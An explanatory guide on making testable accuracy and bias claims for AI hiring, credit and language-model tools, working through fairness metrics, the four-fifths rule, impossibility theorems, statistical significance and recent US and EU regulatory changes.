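# Showing that enterprise AI models are unbiased and accurate: tests, documentation and audits

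## What does it mean to call a deployed model unbiased and accurate?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, score borrowers, pull figures out of contracts and answer customers' questions. Buyers, regulators and courts ask the companies behind these systems to show that they are accurate and unbiased. A system is accurate if its outputs are correct often enough for the job. In ordinary speech, "unbiased" means roughly that the system does not put some groups of people at a disadvantage without good reason. Both terms need more precise definitions before they can be tested, and people who disagree about whether a product is biased often mean different things by the word.

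Some of these systems, such as résumé screeners and credit models, score or select people. They produce a number or a yes/no decision, and anyone with the records can count how often it was right. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, write, extract information or answer questions, so somebody has to judge their output before anyone can count how often it was right. A system can belong to both groups, as when an employer asks a language model to pick candidates.

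*Article 3* of the EU AI Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A firm that sells hiring software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

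### What a claim has to state

Some real sales language comes close to the slogan "our screening tool is 95% accurate and bias-free". *In the Matter of Aon Consulting, Inc* (2024) is a complaint about a large seller of hiring tests, sent by the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights organisation, to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. It quotes web pages on which Aon called its tests "bias-free" and "fair" and promised "no adverse impact". The complaint alleges that these phrases deceive buyers, but that is not a finding. Nobody could check the phrases as worded. Another Aon statement in the complaint is closer to being checkable: in a case study, candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to candidates who did not. This gives a measure and two groups to compare, but no figure for "similar".

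To make the slogan testable, the company has to fill in six things:

- the task, such as "invite to interview or reject" (and not "find talent");
- the population, given as a rule that would let an outsider draw the same sample of applicants or documents;
- the measure, meaning which rate, and against whose idea of the right answer;
- the threshold, a figure fixed before the test, at which the company would admit that the claim had failed;
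- the date, both of the cases and of the test;
- the system version, including its settings.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a similar list: object, population, conditions, outcome and period, with the system version counted under the period. Reynolds worries that using the same term for a test and for real work hides differences between them. For example, a developer tests a model on "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", but the test supplied all the relevant texts, while the firm's lawyers have to find them.

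Even when everyone agrees on the score, an accuracy claim depends on the population of questions it covers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two things that a single accuracy figure can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of test questions. Generalized accuracy, which buyers nearly always want to know, is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of them. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

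*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators may measure a metric consistently and report it accurately, yet use it to support a claim it doesn't justify. For example, if a hiring tool's output counts as "correct" when it agrees with what the company's recruiters decided last year, a score of 95% shows that the tool imitates those recruiters well, but not whether they chose well.

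### The model and the system around it

When a company refers to its model, it usually means a model plus many other parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairly clear test for separating them. The model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects everything. Under this test, the system includes a language model's standing instructions, the database from which it retrieves documents, and the temperature setting, which affects how it picks its next word. Filters can belong to either the model or the rest of the system, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. By the same reasoning, a résumé screener's cut-off score is part of the system, so a deployer who lowers it from 70 to 60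 lets more people through without changing the model.

These surrounding parts can move results a long way. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same model weights through two commercial hosting services on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. The scores were 26.12 and 62.25. One service refused any request with more than four images, although the test allowed for thirteen; the other cut long answers short. The researchers, who work for the company Iterate.ai, ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much of the gap is chance. Their definition of the thing under test has eight components:

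- the model and its revision;
- the hosting route;
- the numerical precision;
- the reasoning-effort setting;
- the limits on text, images and tool calls;
- the tools themselves;
- the required output format;
- the testing software.

Bias results can change in the same way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested that year's leading models on pairs of applications that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the pairs almost equally. When the prompt also included a company's name, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models are old now, but any provider that tests with a short prompt and sells a product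 with a long one has the same problem.

Sellers have also wrongly inferred how a whole product behaves from one component, the documents it retrieves. Legal-research companies advertised tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because the tools draw on trusted databases. According to Reynolds, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

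Then there is the human reviewer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, where software recommends candidates and recruiters decide whom to contact. They divided the rate at which women reached the list by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
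|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched further | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose which vacancies to consult the software for, so some of the difference between the last two rows may come from the kind of job. Even so, a test of the software alone would have given 0.70, while the service's actual contacts when recruiters used the software gave 0.85.

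Adding a reviewer does not always help this much. Reynolds describes a hypothetical tool that leaves out a controlling precedent on one request in five. Lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in its drafts, but nobody asked them to look for omissions, so a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

Responsibility is therefore split between the provider, which knows the model and how it tested it, and the deployer, which knows its own applicants, its cut-off and what its reviewers do. But providers are still responsible for claiming that a model is "unbiased and accurate", because the EU AI Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose and counts sales materials among the places where a provider specifies that purpose.

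### Four outcomes and a worked example

A yes/no decision has four possible outcomes, and most measures of accuracy and bias are fractions calculated from the counts of these outcomes. The numbers for the résumé screener in this example are invented, and were chosen to make the slogan's "95% accurate" true.

An employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, such as men and women or younger and older applicants. The screener scores each résumé and passes everyone at or above the cut-off to an interview. Two experienced recruiters, who see neither the scores nor the groups, read all 1,000 résumés against the written job requirements and mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified. The employer judges the screener against these marks, which are called the reference set.

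| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| True positives (qualified, passed) | 285 | 114 | 399 |
| False negatives (qualified, rejected) | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| False positives (unqualified, passed) | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| True negatives (unqualified, rejected) | 285 | 266 | 551 |

For the whole pool the rates are:

- accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: (399 + 551) / 1,000 = 95%;
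- selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool passed: (399 + 29) / 1,000 = 42.8%;
- true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom it passed: 399 / 420 = 95%;
- false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it passed: 29 / 580 = 5%;
- precision, the share of those passed who were in fact qualified: 399 / 428 = 93.2%;
- base rate, the share of applicants who were qualified at all: 420 / 1,000 = 42%.

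What a metric shows depends mostly on its denominator, the group over which it is calculated. In hiring, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) points out, the true positive rate ignores unqualified applicants, and the selection rate measures how often a tool hires, not whether it hires correctly. Accuracy can be high even when a tool finds no qualified applicants. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants were qualified, a tool that rejected everybody would be right 950 times, making it 95% accurate.

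The same counts work for a language model when the question has a yes/no answer, such as whether a contract contains a termination clause. For free text, a person or a second program must first mark each statement right or wrong.

### Four meanings of bias

The "bias" in "bias-free" can mean at least four things. (Engineers also use the word for an ordinary part of a neural network that has nothing to do with fairness, and *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) tries to clear up the confusion.) *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, warns against grouping different biases under the single heading of "fairness", because each needs its own audit.

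Unequal selection is the easiest to see. The screener passes 300 of 600 applicants in group A (50%) and 128 of 400 in group B (32%). The related legal idea is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has an unequal effect on a protected group, such as a race or sex, whatever the intent. US practice has a rule of thumb for when such a gap looks suspicious, called the four-fifths rule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) states that under this rule, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

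A tool has unequal error rates if it makes mistakes more often with one group than with another. The screener's error rates are equal, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Statisticians call this equality "equalized odds". *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that its appeal is that it takes the true outcome into account, so the tool isn't penalized when fewer people in one group are qualified. But "qualified" is somebody's judgement. If the two recruiters undervalue the kind of experience that group B tends to have, equal error rates show only that the tool's decisions reflect their view. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) lists equal predictive power as another standard alongside equal error rates. The screener does less well on that standard, because its precision is 95% for group A (285 of 300) and 89%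 for group B (114 of 128).

Most people seem to understand bias as treating like cases differently. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that people involved in hiring, when asked to define fairness, overwhelmingly said that similar job seekers should get similar decisions. Group totals cannot show whether a model does this, because a screener could reject a woman and pass a man with the same résumé while its errors still balanced out across the pool. The usual check is a paired test, which runs the same case twice and changes only a group signal, such as a name. Deciding which applicants count as similar is harder, and no formula can do it.

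Political slant is the meaning of bias closest to the US government's definition of unbiased AI in its own purchasing, and it mainly concerns language models. An answer can be neutral in the sense that it follows an even-handed procedure, aims to favour nobody, or in fact favours nobody. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls for the view that a single policy cannot satisfy all three. Developers instead approximate neutrality, for example by declining to answer or setting out several reasonable views.

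The screener is therefore biased when measured by selection rate or precision, but not when measured by error rates. It has not been tested for whether it treats similar cases alike. Political slant is hardly a concern because the tool does not generate text.

### The slogan rewritten

With these terms, the provider could say something like this:

> Version 4.2 of the screener sorts applicants for warehouse-supervisor jobs at one US employer into "interview" and "reject", using a cut-off score of 70 and before any human review. In September 2026, we tested it on all 1,000 people who applied between January and June 2026. We aimed to show that at least 93% of its decisions match those of two recruiters who had not seen the scores, and that the true positive rates of groups A and B differ by no more than 2 percentage points, as do their false positive rates. The screener matched the recruiters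 on 95% of decisions, and both differences were zero. It selected 50% of group A and 32% of group B for interview.

The revised claim is much worse advertising, but it can be proved wrong. It replaces "bias-free" with one meaning of bias that the provider tested for, and it reports a selection gap that a buyer's lawyers will want to discuss. A hospital that hires nurses could not rely on the result, and the provider could not apply it to version 4.3 without another test.

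### Kinds of evidence, and who asks for them

Evidence for such a claim comes in four kinds, and different people ask for each.

In most purchases, documents come first, though they give only the provider's own account. Buyers ask for a model card, which briefly states a model's purpose, test results and limits. The EU AI Act's counterpart is the "instructions for use", in which the provider tells the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly.

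Providers use tests to measure a model's performance before sale, and a cautious deployer repeats them on its own cases. Reynolds makes a good case that a law firm can decide about a particular workflow by sampling its own requests and counting defects in the memos its lawyers have already reviewed, without first establishing that the model is good at legal reasoning in general.

In an audit, an outside party checks the model. Some hiring laws require an independent bias audit, and large customers may ask for one even when the law doesn't require it. European regulators want a conformity assessment for high-risk systems to show that they meet the law's requirements. In some cases, an outside body carries out the assessment.

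Monitoring covers what happens after launch, when applicants, documents and software versions change. The EU AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the provider's work of collecting experience from systems in use and looking for anything that needs correcting. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report by NIST staff, argues that evaluations before deployment are valuable, but that someone must also watch how systems behave in real settings as companies and governments build AI into more of their work. The deployer holds much of the data needed for this, such as which applicants the tool rejected.

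## How is bias measured in a tool that scores or selects people?

This example uses the same 1,000 applicants as the earlier one, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, but a weaker tool. The tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in both groups.

### The measures and their formulas

TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in one group, and N for all its applicants. In these terms, the rates defined earlier are:

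- selection rate = (TP + FP) / N;
- true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN);
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN);
- precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP);
- base rate (p) = (TP + FN) / N.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone sets a cut-off. If a tool gives 100 people a 0.7 probability of being qualified, about 70 of them should be. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, which requires only that a given score mean the same likelihood in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires that likelihood to match the score. If only half of the people scored at 0.7 in each group were qualified,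 the tool would meet the first definition but not the second.

A tool that only produces scores has no selection rate until somebody chooses a cut-off. (New York City's rules for hiring tools get round this by counting the share of each group that scores above the median.)

### One tool, several verdicts

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 120 |
| True positives | 240 | 96 |
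| False negatives | 60 | 24 |
| False positives | 60 | 56 |
| True negatives | 240 | 224 |
| Selection rate | 300 / 600 = 50% | 152 / 400 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 240 / 300 = 80% | 96 / 120 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 300 = 20% | 56 / 280 = 20% |
| Precision | 240 / 300 = 80% | 96 / 152 = 63% |
| Accuracy | 480 / 600 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% |

The impact ratio is 38 / 50 = 0.76, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule even though its error rates and accuracy are the same for both groups. Precision also differs between the groups. One in five of the group A candidates interviewers meet will be unqualified, compared with more than one in three from group B, and interviewers may draw the wrong conclusion about group B.

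The selection gap follows from the base rates. A group's selection rate is made up of the qualified people who pass and the unqualified people who pass:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group A this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and for group B it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one line from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

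which here is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The second factor measures how well the tool tells qualified people from unqualified ones. The stronger screener of the earlier example, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, had a gap of 18 points and an impact ratio of 0.64. A perfect tool would pass exactly 50% and 30%, for a ratio of 0.60. So as long as base rates differ and error rates stay equal, improving the tool makes its impact ratio worse.

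If a tool has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in every group, its selection rates are also equal only if the groups have equal base rates or TPR equals FPR, which means the tool selects no better than chance. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers would repay on time (2,000 of 6,000), but only a tenth of the young workers would (200 of 2,000). In one scenario, the bank passes 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad risks in both groups. Selection rates and error rates are then equal across the groups, but the preselection is useless because it doesn't separate good risks from bad ones.

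All of this assumes the base rates are accurate, but recruiters who undervalue group B would lower its base rate. Bargh and his co-authors recommend checking for unequal base rates before enforcing or relying on equal selection rates.

### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines expressly exclude the federal laws on age and disability.

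The text that follows the rule allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. Recruiting matters because a drive that brings in many unqualified applicants from group B lowers that group's base rate, which lowers the impact ratio in the formula above even if the tool hasn't changed.

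The guidelines also look first at the whole hiring process. If it has no adverse impact, agencies will usually not expect an employer to examine each component. A screener with a ratio of 0.76 can therefore be part of a process that passes, and a process can fail even if its screener passes.

A single cut-off for a ratio can give odd results. In the worked table, group B needs only eight more passes, 160 instead of 152, to reach 0.80. Comparing rejection rates instead (50% against 62%) gives 0.81, above the cut-off, for the same decisions. And if one group's selection rate is 2% and the other's is 1%, the ratio is 0.5 even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and arithmetically straightforward, but identifies many ambiguities in its definition and use.

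The four-fifths ratio helps with only the first of three steps in a Title VII disparate-impact case. First, the person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.76 may therefore have a good defence, and one with a ratio of 0.85 could still lose. Software makers often treat the ratio as if it were the law, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) argues that the field of responsible AI has mistaken one part of disparate-impact law for the whole.

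The EEOC is now abandoning the four-fifths rule. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) set out how existing Title VII requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid those outcomes. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), an item on a small HR news site, reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule.

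Disparate-impact liability remains because it is in the statute. The National Law Review, which had expected the change to take effect in January 2027, quotes the EEOC as saying the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers will probably keep calculating the ratio, since people can still sue over unequal effects and New York City still requires audits that report it.

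### Why precision and error rates cannot both be equal

Selection rates are not the only measure that conflicts with equal error rates. Precision does too, and the reason again takes a few lines of algebra. Out of N applicants, p × N × TPR are true positives and (1 − p) × N × FPR are false positives. Precision fixes the ratio between those two numbers, because false positives divided by true positives equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

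(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and, rearranged,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B it is 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8, which is also 0.20 because the larger second factor offsets the smaller first one. If the employer requires 80% precision in both groups and keeps TPR at 80%, group B's FPR has to fall to 8.6%, or 24 of its 280 unqualified applicants. An unqualified person in group A is then more than twice as likely to get an interview as one in group B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.60.

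Chouldechova derived this formula to settle an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. A "positive" here is a person the tool rates as high-risk, so a positive result is unfavourable. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered that it had equal precision, meaning that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups.

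ProPublica and Northpointe were both correct. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found recidivism rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raises the ratio further. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance by moving the cut-off while keeping precision equal.

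Her result is that if base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The formula also allows a tool that passes no unqualified people but misses the same share of qualified people in each group. Such a tool has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in every group.

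### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem for scores that nobody has yet turned into yes or no. They set three conditions:

- calibration within each group, in their stricter sense;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that truly qualified people get the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for unqualified people.

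A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof can be sketched with averages. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate. That average is also a mixture of the qualified members' average score, x, and the unqualified members' average, y:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

If a tool's scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals p, the share of its members who are qualified. This means px + (1 − p)y = p, where x is the average score of qualified people and y is the average score of unqualified people. Balance requires x and y to be the same for both groups, but for fixed x and y the equation has only one solution for p, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). For example, if 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and unqualified people average 0.2 in both groups, then qualified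 people must average 0.80 in group A and 0.53 in group B. Qualified people in group B therefore get lower scores on average, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human decision-makers, because it holds however the scores are made. An employer would therefore face the same constraint if it went back to using recruiters.

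### How much room is left

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) observes that practitioners are usually comfortable with approximate guarantees, and treats the impossibility theorem as less of an obstacle for that reason. Kleinberg and colleagues did cover the approximate case, and showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The disagreement is largely about what "nearly" means in numbers.

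*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) supplies a usable bound. For a calibrated score, take the gap between the groups in the average score of qualified people and the same gap for unqualified people. A weighted average of the two gaps must be at least

(difference in base rates) × (average distance between score and outcome)

where the outcome is 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified. If base rates differ by 20 points and the score is off by 0.3 on average, the gaps must average at least 0.06. If base rates differ by 2 points, the minimum is 0.006, which no one would notice. So the theorem has force where groups differ a lot and prediction is poor, and a company can find out which case it is in from figures it should already have.

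*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) takes another approach, requiring calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the yes/no decisions made from them. The worked table could come from a tool that meets both requirements. If the people who pass have an average score of 0.80 in group A and 0.63 in group B, the scores can be calibrated while the cut-off gives equal error rates. By the formula, precision must still differ between the groups.

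A tool can also stay calibrated while equalising a single error rate, such as the share of qualified people it misses. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that this can work, but widens the gap in the other error rate. The method ignores the tool's information about some people, chosen at random, which is hard to defend to the person concerned. The paper also argues that no method that does both makes fewer errors. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can instead equalise error rates, but for US employers this would conflict with the Office of Legal Counsel's view that altering results to change the racial balance is itself discrimination.

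All these results assume that base rates are fixed, but people may respond to how they are judged, for instance by taking a course if qualified people really do get interviews. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that base rates can then converge, so that equal error rates and equal precision become compatible. But if one group generally finds it harder to qualify, this works only if that group is also given a larger reward. An employer or a bank seems unlikely to do that openly.

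### Gaps that come from chance

The 50% and 38% in the example are estimates of the tool's true rates, based on one batch of applicants. Another batch would give different numbers.

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 people in one group and 7 of 20 in another. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.70, well below four-fifths. One more pass in the smaller group would have brought it to exactly 0.80. The usual check divides the difference in rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference to expect from luck:

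z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

Here r is a group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants, so z is 0.15 / 0.118, or about 1.3. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the true rates are equal, a z that extreme happens by chance about one time in twenty, while a z of 1.3 or more in either direction happens about one time in five, so this difference is not statistically significant.

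That does not show that the tool is unbiased. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.37 to 1.31, so the data are consistent with a tool that badly disadvantages the smaller group and with one that favours it. Whether the tool passes depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden. Here, 7 out of 20 is too little evidence to overturn a presumption that the tool treats the groups equally, but a provider required to show that the ratio is at least 0.8 would fail with the same figures.

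In a large sample, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of applicants while the rates stay the same doubles the z-score.

| Passed in one group | Passed in the other | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 300 of 600 | 152 of 400 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
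| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The one-percentage-point gap in the last row has the highest z in the table. It is almost certainly real, but for most purposes it is trivial. Because significance depends on sample size, a large job site that tests only for significance will flag trivial gaps, and a small employer can miss serious ones. This is why the federal guidelines covered practical as well as statistical significance, and why a report that gives the counts and an interval beside the ratio is more useful than one that only calls the result "significant".

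Error rates need even larger samples, because each is calculated on only part of a group. The rewritten claim in the earlier example allowed TPR to differ by 2 percentage points between groups, and the provider observed no difference. But the test included only 300 qualified applicants in group A and 120 in group B. With a TPR of 95%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points either way. The claim is true of the applicants tested, but the provider can't rule out a difference of more than 2 points among future applicants.

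### Small and intersecting groups

A tool can look fair on sex and fair on race and still disadvantage people who combine the two. Take 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants passed | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants passed | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women pass at the same rate, as do Black and white applicants. But Black women pass at 40%, compared with 60% for Black men and white women, a ratio of 0.67.

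Checking for bias by combinations of sex and race or ethnicity can leave very few people in some groups. The federal guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups, which makes ten combinations. A racial or ethnic group that makes up 2% of 1,000 applicants has 20 members, or about ten of each sex if the group is evenly split.

Small groups also distort the results for other groups, because the impact ratio compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. If a tool passes half of every group in the long run, seven or more people in a group of ten will still pass about one time in six by chance. The highest rate is then at least 70%, so a large group with a 50% rate gets an impact ratio of 0.71 or less. With many groups, at least one comparison will usually look bad.

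When numbers are "too small to be reliable", the federal text suggests looking at a longer period or at results from the same procedure used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. A provider with many customers is well placed to combine results across them, provided that their jobs and applicants are alike. Pooling data also requires that the tool has not changed in the meantime. Where neither remedy works, the result for that group is unknown, though a table of ratios tends to hide this.

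### When nobody recorded the group

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group, which many companies don't have. The best way to get it is to ask people, on a form kept away from the tool and the recruiters. Some will decline, which can distort the results if they differ from those who answer. In the worked table, suppose 40 of the 152 group B applicants who passed leave the question blank and everyone else answers. Group B's measured selection rate becomes 112 of 360, or 31%, and the impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.62. A cautious analyst shows the people who declined as a separate row and calculates how much the result could change if they all belonged to one group.

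The alternative is to infer the group from a person's name and address. US lenders rely on this because, outside home loans, they generally may not ask applicants their race. The common method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 20% of people with a certain surname are Black and 80% are white, and a Black person is five times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 20/80 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 56%. An analyst who classifies as Black everyone whose probability is above 50% will misclassify about 44 of every 100 applicants like this one.

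Assigning people to the wrong group usually hides gaps. If a fifth of the people placed in each group really belong to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to who passes, the worked example's rates of 50% and 38% become 47.6% and 40.4%. The ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to meet it. If the mistakes are related to the outcome, they can instead make the gap look larger. For example, a method that recognises Black applicants mainly when they live in segregated, poorer neighbourhoods will leave better-off Black borrowers out of the group, and may exaggerate the gap in approvals. Disability is also hard to infer from names and addresses.

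Under the federal guidelines, agencies could infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep data on it if the employer also had fewer workers from a group than the labour market would suggest. US policy has since moved the other way. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that on 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have used the figures to make decisions by race and sex, and that the agency can still subpoena data in an investigation. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The reports helped investigators decide where to look, but they could not show whether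 a screening tool was biased because they covered existing staff, not applicants.

In the EU, the obstacle to measuring bias has been data-protection law, which restricts the use of "special category" data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) extend that permission to AI models and systems more widely, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The use must be strictly necessary, and a company has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first. It must also replace names with codes, control who has access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. This change does not require companies to test for bias.

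### Choosing a measure

A tool cannot satisfy every measure at once, so someone has to choose which ones to use. The sensible choice depends on how the decision affects people and on what anyone can find out afterwards.

In hiring, selection rates usually come first, partly for legal reasons and partly because comparing them requires no reference set. As Bargh and colleagues note, equal error rates require reliable knowledge of the right answers, and an employer seldom knows how the people it rejected would have done. Chouldechova considers equal selection well suited to jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may call for it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A low ratio between two groups' selection rates does not show where the gap comes from. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.76 can build a reference set from a sample of applicants and compare true positive rates.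 If those are equal, as in the worked table, the gap comes from the base rates, and the next question is whether the definition of "qualified" is fair and necessary for the job. If they differ, the tool is missing a larger share of the qualified people in one group.

Lenders can see whether the loans they grant are repaid but have no outcome data for the ones they refuse, so they can measure precision among approved borrowers but can only estimate how many good borrowers they turned away. Calibration matters because lenders set prices and limits from the predicted risk. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 80% in another, a single price overcharges the first group or undercharges the second. Forcing equal selection rates can harm the people it is meant to help. In the imaginary bank, a perfect tool would pass a third of the experienced workers. To pass a third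 of the young workers too, the bank would have to approve 667 of them, of whom only 200 would repay on time. But a creditworthy young applicant has good reason to care about the true positive rate, which a calibrated score does not equalise.

Equal selection makes little sense in medicine when a disease really is more common in one group, since equal referral rates would leave sick people untreated or send healthy people for tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice of measure on how the result will be used. When a screening test leads to a second look, a false alarm means an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case may be fatal, so equal false negative rates may matter most. For a risk score that a physician reads against one threshold for all patients, calibration makes the score usable. A hospital may therefore need different measures for two tools that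 predict the same disease.

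## How is bias tested in a language model?

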